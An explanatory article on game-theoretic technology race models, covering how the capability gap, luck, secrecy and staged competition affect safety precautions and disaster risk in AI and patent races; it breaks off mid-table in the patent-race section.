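# When a wider lead makes a technology race less safe: capability gaps in dynamic race models

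## The one-shot race in which a wider gap means more safety

In a technology race, firms or states compete to be first to build the same technology, because arriving first is worth much more than arriving second. Economists have built mathematical models of such races since the late 1970s, at first to study industrial research and patents. In those early models, a racer could lose only its money or the prize. Some later models add the risk that a carelessly built technology causes a disaster that harms everyone, including the builder's rivals. Precautions make the disaster less likely but slow down whoever takes them.

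The atomic bomb is the recurring example in this literature. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) recall in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller thought a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but his colleagues kept worrying until the Trinity test of 1945. The United States continued partly because it feared that Germany would get a bomb first. Most of the recent models are motivated by AI.

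Much of the theory depends on the capability gap, which is how far the leading racer (the leader) is ahead of the one behind (the laggard) in its ability to build the technology. A gap of zero is called parity, or a tie. Governments try to change the gap. In 2022, for instance, the United States subsidised chip factories at home and tightened its limits on chip exports to China. Whether a wider gap makes a race safer therefore matters in practice, but theorists have not settled on one answer. The best-known model is a simple one in which the leader builds more safely the further ahead it is. Models in which the race unfolds over time and the lead can change hands often give a different answer, for reasons that are easiest to see after studying the simple model.

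### The model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability equal to its safety level, s, and otherwise ends in disaster.

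Because the subtraction puts capability and safety on one scale, a gap of 1 means that the leader could take every possible precaution and still draw level with a laggard that took none. With a gap of 0.4, the leader could go 40% of the way from no precautions to total safety and still draw level with that laggard.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, the loss a team suffers when a rival wins safely. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain an enmity of 0.4 as regarding another firm's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins and has no reason to cut corners, while a team with an enmity of 1 minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

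To work out what the teams do, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player could do better by changing only its own choice. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give the example of two friends who have different favourite coffee shops, but would each rather sit with the other than sit alone. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium.

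An equilibrium can be worse for every player than another possible outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry, each of two prisoners does better by confessing, no matter what the other does. Both therefore confess and serve five years, when they would have served two if both had stayed silent. According to the same entry, economists use equilibria as tools for analysis, not as forecasts of what anyone will observe.

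### Why the leader's safety rises with the gap

The result about the gap belongs to the version of the model with public information, in which every team knows every team's capability. (When a team knows only its own capability, it cannot respond to a gap it cannot see, and the answer changes.)

Take two teams with a gap of Δ, and let the leader choose safety level s. To match the leader's score, the laggard must drop to s − Δ, and to pass the leader it must shave off a sliver more. If it passes, it wins, and its payoff is its own safety level, which is s − Δ near enough. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the laggard's payoff is (1 − e)s. The laggard is indifferent when the two are equal:

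s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s = Δ/e.

If the leader chooses a safety level above that one, the laggard gains by cutting corners and overtaking. At that level the laggard does not gain by overtaking, so the leader keeps its lead. The leader has no reason to go lower, because its payoff is its own safety level. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader's safety level is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

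For example, suppose enmity is 0.8 and the gap is 0.4. If the leader sets its safety at 0.7, the laggard can pass it by setting its own just below 0.3. Passing is then worth almost 0.3 to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the laggard cuts its safety. If the leader sets its safety at 0.5, the laggard has to go below 0.1 to pass. Passing is then worth less than the 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 it gets from letting the leader win, so it no longer gains by cutting.

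Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach this point by cutting safety in turn. Both teams start at total safety. The laggard drops to just under 0.6 and takes the lead, the leader gives up a little safety to get back in front, and the laggard cuts again. They continue, staying about 0.4 apart, until the leader is at 0.5 and the laggard is at 0.1, where the laggard has nothing more to gain.

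If a tied score counts as a win for the leader, some pairs of lower safety levels, such as 0.45 and 0.05, are also equilibria. But in such a pair the laggard has picked a safety level at which it would rather lose than win, which is an odd choice to stick with. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give a good reason to ignore these pairs in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They add some luck to the race, find a single equilibrium, and show that the leader's safety in it approaches the smaller of 1 and Δ/e as the luck shrinks to zero.

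With enmity at 0.8, the formulas give these values:

| Capability gap | Leader's safety level | Laggard's safety level | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0% |

Once the gap equals the enmity, the leader takes every precaution, and widening the gap further changes nothing. At parity, disaster is certain. This extreme result depends on an extreme assumption, that between equal teams the smallest cut in safety wins the race. If two equal teams both chose total safety, each would have an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. In equilibrium each gets nothing, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where individual incentives leave both players worse off.

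Below full safety, only the ratio of gap to enmity matters, so halving enmity raises safety as much as doubling the gap. Bova and colleagues base a policy on this, a windfall clause under which firms commit in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If every firm pledges half the prize to causes that all of them value as highly as their own profits, a loser minds losing only half as much, and an enmity of 0.8 has the same effect as one of 0.4. At a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level then rises from 0.25 to 0.5 without any change in capabilities.

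In this version, the number of teams affects the risk of disaster only by changing the gap between the top two. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and average the risk over all possible gaps. For an enmity of 0.8 and a maximum of 1, their formula gives a risk of about 59% with two teams and 79% with five, because the average gap between the best team and the runner-up falls from a third to a sixth. With two teams, raising the maximum to 4 widens the average gap and lowers the risk to about 19%.

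### Three things that "safety" can mean

The table has separate columns for the leader's precautions, the laggard's precautions, and the disaster risk of the race as a whole, which discussions of races often conflate. In the Armstrong model, the disaster risk is 1 minus the leader's safety level, and the laggard's precautions are not part of the calculation.

Yet the laggard is more reckless than the leader at every gap above zero. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, in the limit where luck disappears, its safety level is (1 − e) times the leader's, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0.8, the laggard takes a fifth of the leader's precautions, and at an enmity of 1 it takes none. This recklessness never causes a disaster directly, because the laggard never wins. It does harm by threatening the leader, which lowers its own safety until the laggard no longer gains by overtaking.

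In the one-shot race, a wider gap raises the safety levels of both the leader and the laggard and lowers the disaster risk, so it hardly matters which of these "safer" refers to. The distinction matters more in other models, where a wider gap could make the leader more careful and the laggard less so. The disaster risk would then depend on who is likely to deploy the technology. Stafford and colleagues, for example, find conditions under which a frustrated laggard is more dangerous than an evenly matched competitor.

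### What the result assumes

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that their model was simple. In a footnote to the 2013 report, they listed refinements they had left out, including fuzzy information about capabilities and a race that plays out over time. The abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), says the results point the way to safer development if they persist in more realistic models, a condition missing from the earlier abstract. The results depend mostly on five assumptions.

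One assumption is that the racer with the best score always wins. If the choices in the table stay the same but the laggard wins one race in ten by luck, the disaster risk at a gap of 0.8 rises from zero to 8%, because the laggard's safety level is only 0.2. At a gap of 0.4, the risk rises from 50% to 54%. The racers would also change their choices if luck counted, so these figures show only where the laggard's low safety level would start to matter.

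The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues defend this almost by definition, since a careless team whose dangerous AI arrives first has won the race. That is reasonable if the only risky act is switching on the finished product. But Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that real races often proceed through a series of tests, each of which may carry its own risk. The United States, for example, failed with a satellite test in December 1957 and succeeded two months later. They therefore also study races in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels. With equal weights, and again keeping the choices in the table fixed, the race with a gap of 0.8, previously the safest in the table, has an overall safety of 0.6 and a disaster risk of 40%.

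The gap is fixed, everyone knows its size, and no team can invest to catch up or pull away. The table therefore compares separate races with different gaps, rather than following one race as the leader pulls further ahead. It leaves out what the leader would have to do or risk to widen the gap, so Δ/e alone does not support advice to widen a lead.

Each team also chooses its safety level once, at the same moment as its rivals. The ratchet describes how teams might gradually reach the equilibrium, but in the model they choose their equilibrium safety levels immediately. A commenter on *AI arms race*, the LessWrong forum post that presented the paper, objected that a laboratory's precautions may change radically over time, and may rise a lot if its leaders come to believe that their current work could be catastrophic. That seems right, and accounting for it requires a model in which a strategy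 is a rule for what to do as the race develops.

The usual solution for such models is a Markov perfect equilibrium. A Markov strategy depends only on the current state of the race, such as the size of the gap and the progress of safety research, and not on how the race got there. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001), which gives a general definition, sums up the idea as "bygones are bygones". Because the same state must always produce the same behaviour, a racer cannot threaten to go at full speed just to punish a rival for breaking a promise last year. A set of Markov strategies is an equilibrium if no racer could gain by departing from its own in any state, including states that the strategies would never lead to. The Markov restriction often reduces a confusing number of equilibria to a few, but it also leaves out some of the threats by which rivals might keep each other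 in check.

Finally, no team in the Armstrong model can wait. A team can become safer only by slowing down, and safety research never advances in the meantime. Changing the available choices can alter the result even in a model without time. Roussel and colleagues let two states choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, which carries none, and they allow catastrophe to be far worse than defeat. They too find that the temptation to race is greatest near parity. But they find conditions, with a larger gap, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking a cautious rival.

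When waiting takes time, the risk of disaster must also depend on time, so theorists use a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per year, the chance of disaster in the next five weeks is always roughly 1%, provided it has not already happened. The chance is 39% over five years and 63% over ten. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the hazard rate is zero while the most advanced firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle, and positive once it goes beyond that. Each firm can change its speed or stop completely at any moment. The leader can therefore make the race safer by stopping while safety research catches up, although a laggard that keeps racing will narrow the gap in the meantime.

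## Luck and hidden capability in one-shot races

The formula for the leader's safety level, Δ/e, assumes that the better score always wins and that both racers know the gap. In models that drop either assumption but still have the racers choose only once, at the same time, the gap often matters less, and under some conditions widening it makes the race more dangerous.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the rest of the Armstrong model, but a higher score (capability minus safety level, which they call performance) now only improves a state's chance of winning, according to a logistic contest function:

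chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the state's performance minus its rival's, and exp(z) means 2.718 raised to the power z. Decisiveness, m, measures how reliably the better performer wins. When m is 0, each racer has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the lead. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 62% of the time when m is 2.5, 73% when m is 5 and 88% when m is 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and both racers' safety levels approach those in the Armstrong model.

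Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when researchers have to search through many ideas for one that works, and high decisiveness when the new technology is the next version of an old one. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) apply this to AI in an earlier draft of the same work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. An AI race would be more decisive if progress came from running known algorithms on more computing power than if it depended on finding a new algorithm.

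The draft also gives the equations that each racer's best choice must satisfy when capabilities are public. They rearrange into a fairly simple rule. Unless a racer is already at the maximum of 1, its safety level is

(1 − e) × (rival's safety level) + 1 / (m × rival's chance of winning).

The last term comes from weighing the harm from a small cut in safety against its benefit. The harm matters to a racer only if it wins, because a loser's precautions have no effect in this version of the model. The benefit is a better chance of winning, and this gain is larger when m is high. A racer whose rival will probably win therefore has little to lose by cutting corners and chooses a low safety level. At parity each racer has an even chance, and the rule gives both a safety level of 2/(em). With enmity e at 0.8, that is 0.25 when m is 10, 0.5 when m is 5, and full safety when m is 2.5, compared with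 zero when there was no luck.

The same equations give the disaster risk at other gaps, again with enmity at 0.8:

| Capability gap | m = 2.5 | m = 5 | m = 10 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 47% | 70% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 6% | 39% | 56% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 7% | 27% | 38% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 12% | 18% | 0% |

Luck makes the race much safer when capabilities are nearly equal, because a small cut in safety no longer decides who wins. But a little luck makes the race more dangerous when the gap is wide. For example, when m is 5 and the gap is 0.8, the leader takes every precaution, so the whole 12% risk comes from the laggard, which has a safety level of only 0.46 and wins 22% of the time.

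When m is 2.5, the effect of the gap changes direction. Two equal racers both choose full safety. As the gap opens, the leader stays at full safety while the laggard, which now expects to lose, starts to cut safety. Between gaps of 0.4 and 0.8, the laggard's safety level falls from 0.83 to 0.71, but its chance of winning also falls, from 36% to 22%. The risk of disaster is the laggard's chance of winning multiplied by its chance of causing a disaster if it wins. This risk peaks at about 7% near a gap of 0.6 and falls to 4% at a gap of 1.2. Luck alone can therefore make an intermediate gap the most dangerous, although 7% is far below the risk that equal racers run in a more decisive race.

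Averaged over many possible pairs of racers, less decisive races are usually safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when racers do not know their rival's capability, risk always rises with decisiveness, unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher with no luck than with almost nothing but luck. In their simulations of the public case, risk climbs steeply with m, then falls slightly above about 20. This may be because a reckless laggard no longer wins once the last of the luck is removed, as happens at a gap of 0.8 in the bottom row of the table.

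The paper illustrates decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was feasible, and the United States then spent heavily and put less emphasis on safety. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which presumably increased its enmity towards Germany. In the model, greater enmity would reduce caution even if decisiveness had stayed the same.

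### When the loser's precautions also count

The model so far assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also analyse the version in which overall safety is a weighted average of both racers' safety levels, with the loser's weight at most a half. The earlier example with equal weights held the racers' choices fixed, but racers would also choose differently under those weights.

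Racers become less careful when the loser's precautions also affect safety, for the same reason that people contribute too little to a shared good. Each racer still bears the full performance loss from its own precautions, but part of its safety now depends on what its rival does. When the racers are equally capable, with enmity at 0.8 and m at 5, giving both racers' precautions equal weight instead of counting only the winner's lowers both safety levels from 0.5 to 0.3 and raises the disaster risk from 50% to 70%. When their capabilities differ, the loser also tends to be the less capable and therefore less careful racer, which adds to the risk. In simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, risk rises steadily as the loser's precautions get more weight, whether or not racers know each other's capabilities.

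With equal weights and the same enmity and decisiveness, the disaster risk also stays at 70% at every gap from 0 to 0.6. At a gap of 0.4, for example, the payoffs lead the leader to choose a safety level of 0.5 and the laggard 0.1. These average 0.3, the same as at parity.

This happens because the racer more likely to win has more to lose from a disaster. It therefore keeps giving up performance for precautions until the two have equal chances of winning. The laggard sees that the leader is providing safety and cuts its own precautions by the same amount. As in the Armstrong model, the leader becomes safer as the gap widens, but the overall risk falls only once the gap exceeds 0.6 and the laggard has no precautions left to cut. Even at a gap of 0.8, the risk is 64%.

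### When racers cannot see the gap

A racer can respond to the gap only if it knows what the gap is. Armstrong and colleagues also solve a version of their no-luck race in which each team knows its own capability, x, but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. With two teams, the equilibrium safety level is

s = x / (1 + e),

up to the limit of 1. The rival's actual capability does not appear in the formula, and neither does the gap.

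A numerical example shows why this is an equilibrium. If enmity is 0.8 and the maximum capability is 1, each team's safety level is x/1.8, or five-ninths of its capability x. Its performance is the other four-ninths, so the more capable team always wins. A team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.5 and wins 90% of the time. If it cut its safety by 0.01, it would lose 0.01 in the 90% of races it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.009. The cut would also let it beat rivals with capabilities up to 0.0225 above its own, which adds 2.25 percentage points to its chance of winning. Beating such a rival instead of losing to it is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the expected gain is also 0.009 and the team has no reason to cut.

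More capable teams are safer under this rule because they expect to win and so have more to lose from a disaster. Weak teams take few precautions because they will probably lose anyway. That can reverse the ranking of two races:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Gap | Leader's safety level, capabilities public | Leader's safety level, capabilities private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
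| 0.4 and 0 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

When capabilities are public, the pair with the wider gap is safer because its leader, with a capability of 0.4, can see that its rival is far behind. The leader of the other pair, with a capability of 0.9, can see that its rival is nearly as capable. When capabilities are private, the leader with 0.9 assumes it is probably well ahead and acts more safely. The leader with 0.4 assumes it is probably behind and cuts corners, even though its rival poses no threat.

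How the gap widens also matters. Suppose a government secretly sabotages the weaker team in the first pair, lowering its capability from 0.8 to 0.5. If capabilities were public, the leader's safety level would rise from 0.125 to 0.5. If the leader never learns about the sabotage, its safety level does not change. Raising the leader's own capability would make it more careful in both cases.

Leaders in secret races do not respond to the gap, but they are still more careful on average when it is wide. This is because a wide gap is only possible when the leader is fairly capable, and capable teams are more careful. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.8, the leader's average safety level is 0.28 in races that are almost tied and 0.39 in races with a gap of 0.4. Someone who compared many such races might wrongly conclude that wide gaps make leaders careful.

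### Whether secrecy makes the race safer

Averaged over all possible pairs, the race can be riskier with public capabilities or with private ones. Much depends on how widely capabilities vary compared with what a team can gain by cutting corners. For two teams with an enmity of 0.8, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these average risks:

| What each team knows | Capabilities from 0 to 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 2 |
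|---|---|---|
| Both capabilities | 59% | 35% |
| Only its own | 63% | 27% |
| Neither | 38% | 0% |

In this model, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team without this information cannot tell whether it is weak enough to need to gamble, or close enough to a rival for a small cut in safety to matter. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this situation, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

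The two other rows change places because the danger comes from different pairs. With public capabilities, the dangerous races are near ties. With private capabilities they are races won by a weak team, which can happen only if both teams are weak. As the range of capabilities widens, both become rarer, but two weak teams become rare faster than two similar ones. At an enmity of 0.8, the formulas make public capabilities the riskier case once the maximum passes about 1.54. At an enmity of 0.9 the crossover is at 1.44. (The inequality that Emery-Xu and colleagues print would put it at 2.84, which conflicts with the earlier formulas. A graph in their August 2023 manuscript marks the two risks as equal at 1.44.)

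Luck makes public capabilities safer relative to private ones. In simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 1.44, public capabilities are riskier than private ones when m is above about 6 and safer when m is lower, meaning luck matters more. Openness is dangerous when racers are nearly tied, which is also when luck reduces the danger most. A racer that cannot see its rival's capability is already quite uncertain about who will win, so additional luck changes its behaviour less.

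The differences on either side of the crossover are modest. Emery and colleagues report that when m is 4, average safety is 0.69 with public capabilities and 0.64 with private ones. When m is 7, it is 0.53 with public capabilities and 0.55 with private ones. Someone deciding whether to publish a laboratory's capabilities would need to know the race's decisiveness fairly well before relying on such a small difference, and nobody has a good way to measure decisiveness. The calculation also leaves out the effects of secrecy during a race. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress during a race makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

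Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four historical cases, one for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private capabilities. The space race is their example of a small, public gap. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States, a close second, hurried to catch up. Their example of a large, public gap is the countries that accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of starting a race they would lose. Their example of a small, private gap is South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons without prompting a race.

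The remaining case is the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built its own missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. The authors call them illustrations, and chose one for each combination without measuring capability, enmity or safety. A fast missile build-up is also not necessarily a careless one. The cases can be read in more than one way. In the manuscript, the Soviet leaders proceed slowly because they know they are ahead, but in the published article they are bluffing in the hope that the Americans will give up. The model fits both accounts, so the missile race is weak evidence for it.

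### Pausing or racing

In all these models a racer can cut its safety a little at a time, and a disaster is never worse than the worst possible defeat. Roussel and colleagues change both features. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all economically relevant work. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe only if that state wins. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. They chose the two options because they think governments decide between policies, not between slightly different levels of safety.

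A state gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C in a catastrophe, where C can be larger than 1. W, the winner's advantage, has the same effect as enmity. The chance of winning is again a logistic function, with a parameter σ equal to 1/m, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10. This parameter is another measure of luck, because one of the two states always wins in the formula, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

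Depending on the gap and the cost of catastrophe, the model has four possible results:

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause, and this is the only equilibrium.
- In Preemption, the only equilibrium is for both to race.
- In Trust, both pausing and both racing are equilibria. The states would each prefer the pause, but neither wants to be the only one that stops.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

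The formulas in their appendix make it possible to follow the disaster risk from one result to the next. Take a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with little luck (σ = 0.1) and a catastrophe three times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 3):

| Capability gap | Equilibrium behaviour | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both pause, or both race | 0% or 15% |
| 0.13 | Both race | 15% |
| 0.2 | Leader pauses, laggard races | 5.7% |
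| 0.5 | Leader pauses, laggard races | 0.4% |

At parity, a state that pauses alongside its rival has an even chance of a safe win and a payoff of 0.5. Breaking the pause would raise its chance of winning to 82%, but the 15% risk of catastrophe would reduce its payoff to 0.33, so the pause is stable. If the rival is already racing, though, joining in gives a payoff of −0.03 and pausing gives −0.19, so mutual racing is stable too.

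At a gap of 0.2, the laggard has only a 12% chance of winning if both states pause. Racing while the leader pauses raises that chance to 38% and the laggard's payoff from 0.12 to 0.15. The leader can expect this and still pauses, because pausing gives it a 62% chance of winning and a payoff of 0.45. Racing would raise its chance of winning to 88% but lower its payoff to 0.30, because either state's victory could then lead to a catastrophe. When only the laggard races, the risk of catastrophe is 5.7%, which is its 38% chance of winning times its 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins.

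The risk is higher at gaps of about 0.12 to 0.14 than at smaller or larger gaps. In this range, the laggard is far enough behind to break a pause, but the leader's advantage is too small for it to let the laggard race alone. Both race, and the risk is 15%. At a gap of 0.5, the laggard still races but wins only 3% of the time.

Whether a wider gap raises the risk therefore depends on what the states would have done at parity. If they would have trusted each other and paused, moving from parity to a gap of 0.2 raises the risk from zero to 5.7%. If they would have raced, the same move lowers it from 15% to 5.7%. The theory does not determine which equilibrium they would reach, which Roussel and colleagues think depends on diplomacy and on how well each state can signal its intentions.

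Risk rises with the gap only if the cost of catastrophe, C, is also within a certain range. With the other values unchanged, a mutual pause is stable at parity only if C is above about 1.6. At lower values, the risk starts at 15% and can only fall as the gap widens. When C is above about 4.2, even a laggard that is hopelessly behind will not break a pause, so both states pause at wide gaps. Reducing the winner's advantage, W, has a similar effect. If W falls from 1 to 0.7 while C stays at 3, there is no longer any gap at which the laggard gains by racing against a leader that pauses.

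More luck also removes the incentive to race. If σ doubles to 0.2 (a decisiveness of 5), the extra performance from racing raises a state's chance of winning by too little to justify the risk. Both states then pause at every gap, including parity, and mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

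## Races run in stages: who pushes harder, the leader or the laggard

In the models so far, each racer makes only one choice, so a laggard cannot give up after a setback and a leader cannot relax after a success. Economists who study patent races have modelled these reactions since the early 1980s. In their models, firms watch each other's progress and adjust their research spending as the race goes on. The economists mostly want to know whether the leader or the laggard spends more, and whether total spending is highest when the two are level.

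Which racer pushes harder matters for safety if racers speed up by cutting precautions, because the one pushing harder might then be more dangerous. But the patent-race models contain no disaster, and effort in them means spending money. They are easier to follow on those terms before safety is considered.

### Races in which past progress counts for nothing

In the earliest models, such as Glenn Loury's of 1979 and Jennifer Reinganum's of the early 1980s, a firm's hazard rate for making the discovery depends only on its current spending. Suppose two laboratories each spend enough for a hazard rate of 0.1 per year, but one has been searching for nine years and the other started today. They are equally likely to be first, because the older laboratory has learned nothing useful from its nine years of failure.

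Economists call a race memoryless when a firm's past work doesn't improve its chance of winning. Doraszelski (2003) points out in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* that neither firm is ever ahead in such a race, so both spend the same. One laboratory might be permanently better at turning money into discoveries, but neither can build a lead through its work. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) therefore argue in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that these contests are not really races, and study what happens when experience does count.

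### When a small lead ends the race

In the first model, a firm's hazard rate rises with its experience, measured by the time it has spent on research. Every active firm works at the same pace, so a late starter can never catch up in experience, although it may still make the discovery first. The prize is large enough to reward one firm, but if two firms stayed in until the end, both would lose money on average.

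Under these conditions, if one firm starts even a day before the other, the later firm drops out immediately. A firm with enough experience is so close to a discovery that it will stay in the race whatever its rival does. The leader reaches that point first. The laggard, a day behind, would then expect to lose money by continuing, so it would quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the laggard drops out at the start rather than spend money on a race it would later abandon.

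Economists call this ε-preemption, where ε (epsilon) stands for a lead as small as you like. The laggard quits even if it would have had a 49% chance of winning had both continued, because it has no way to become the favourite and drive the leader out. But if the prize were large enough to make the whole race worthwhile for both firms, neither would quit.

A laggard that can leapfrog the leader has a reason to stay in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues give two ways this can happen. In one, the firms must make a preliminary discovery before they can start on the final one. A laggard that happens to make the preliminary discovery first takes the lead despite having less experience, and the former leader may then drop out. Depending on the costs and the odds, the laggard may quit at the start, stay until a certain date or stay throughout.

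The other way is for a firm to move without its rival seeing. Each firm learns what its rival did in a period only when that period ends. In each period a firm can stop, take one step towards the invention, or take two steps, which costs more than twice as much as one. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has taken more steps in total gets the patent, and a tie is settled at random.

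Suppose the prize is worth 10, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3, and the leader has one step left:

- If the laggard also has one step left, both firms take two steps. Each pays 3 for an even chance of the prize. They would have had the same chance for 1 each if both had gone slowly.
- If the laggard has two steps left, it can draw level only by taking both while the leader takes one. Neither firm can afford to be predictable. The leader takes two steps 40% of the time and one step otherwise, and the laggard takes two steps 40% of the time and quits otherwise.
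- If the laggard has three steps left, it quits, and the leader finishes at the cheaper pace.

The two firms' combined spending averages 6 in the first case, 3 in the second and 1 in the third. A laggard that is slightly behind keeps racing, but total spending still falls as the gap widens. If the firms could observe each other more often, the laggard would give up at a smaller gap, and with continuous observation any lead would end the race.

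### Why the leader pushes harder

Few real laggards quit as soon as they fall behind. Two papers from 1987 add luck to every stage, so that a laggard always has some chance. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) find that the leader in a two-stage patent race does more research than the laggard, and that both increase their efforts if the laggard catches up. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) prove similar results for a one-dimensional race, where a single number describes the firms' relative position, as in a tug-of-war. The leader makes the greater effort, and efforts rise as the gap closes. In their second model, a two-dimensional race, these results hold only under certain conditions.

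A best-of-three race shows where the pattern comes from. Two racers compete for a prize of 1, which goes to the first to win two stages. A racer's chance of winning a stage equals its share of the money the two spend on that stage. Neither racer gets back what it spends, even if it wins.

How much a racer spends depends on its stake, the difference between what its position will be worth if it wins the stage and if it loses. If one racer has stake A and the other stake B, the first spends A²B/(A + B)² in equilibrium. If the stakes are equal, each racer spends a quarter of its stake.

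In the last stage, the racers are tied at one win each. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so both stakes are 1 and both racers spend 0.25. Neither can do better by spending more or less. Against a rival spending 0.25, a racer that spends 0.25 has an expected payoff of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Spending either 0.35 or 0.15 would lower that to about 0.23.

When the leader has one win and the laggard has none, the leader gets 1 if it wins the next stage. If it loses, it enters the deciding stage, which is worth only 0.25 because of the spending still to come. Its stake is therefore 0.75. The laggard's stake is 0.25, because winning this stage would only take it to the same deciding stage. The leader spends 0.141 and the laggard 0.047.

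Winning the first stage puts a racer one win ahead, which is worth 0.672, and losing it puts the racer one behind, which is worth 0.016. Each racer therefore has a stake of 0.656 in that stage and spends 0.164 on it.

| Score | Leader's stake | Laggard's stake | Leader's spending | Laggard's spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.328 |
| 1–0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.141 | 0.047 | 0.188 |
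| 1–1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The leader spends three times as much as the laggard because a win gives it the whole prize, while a win for the laggard only forces a deciding stage in which both spend heavily. The leader wins the stage 75% of the time and the race 87.5% of the time. Yet total spending is lower than at either tie, because the laggard is discouraged and the leader does not need to spend much against it. The effect is stronger in a best-of-five race, where the racers together spend only 0.015 on the next stage when one leads by two wins to none.

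Racers tend to work harder as they near the finish, which Doraszelski calls the pure progress effect. Because the leader is nearer, it tends to pull further ahead, a pattern economists call increasing dominance. In such a race, competition is most intense while the racers are level.

### When the laggard pushes harder

Winning the first stage of a best-of-three race brings the leader closer to the finish but doesn't help it win the next stage. In research, though, knowledge from earlier work often does help. A laboratory with ten years of useful results may make the discovery next month even if it spends little this month.

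Doraszelski gives each firm a hazard rate of

h = λu + γz^ψ,

where u is its current research effort and z is its stock of knowledge. The weights λ and γ set how much each matters, and ψ determines whether extra knowledge becomes more or less useful as it builds up. Effort adds to the stock, which also decays as staff leave and results go out of date. When γ is zero, knowledge is useless and the race is memoryless again.

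A firm with a lot of knowledge can ease off, because it will probably make the discovery soon anyway. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect. It works against the pure progress effect and often outweighs it.

A simplified version of the race gives a sense of the size. Hold both knowledge stocks fixed, so that effort affects only the current chance of discovery. The winner gets 1 and the loser nothing, effort u costs u²/2 per year, and the interest rate is 10%. Each unit of knowledge adds 1 to a firm's hazard rate, as does each unit of effort. If the laggard has no knowledge at all, the firms spend these amounts per year:

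| Leader's knowledge | Leader's spending | Laggard's spending | Total | Laggard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.484 | 50% |
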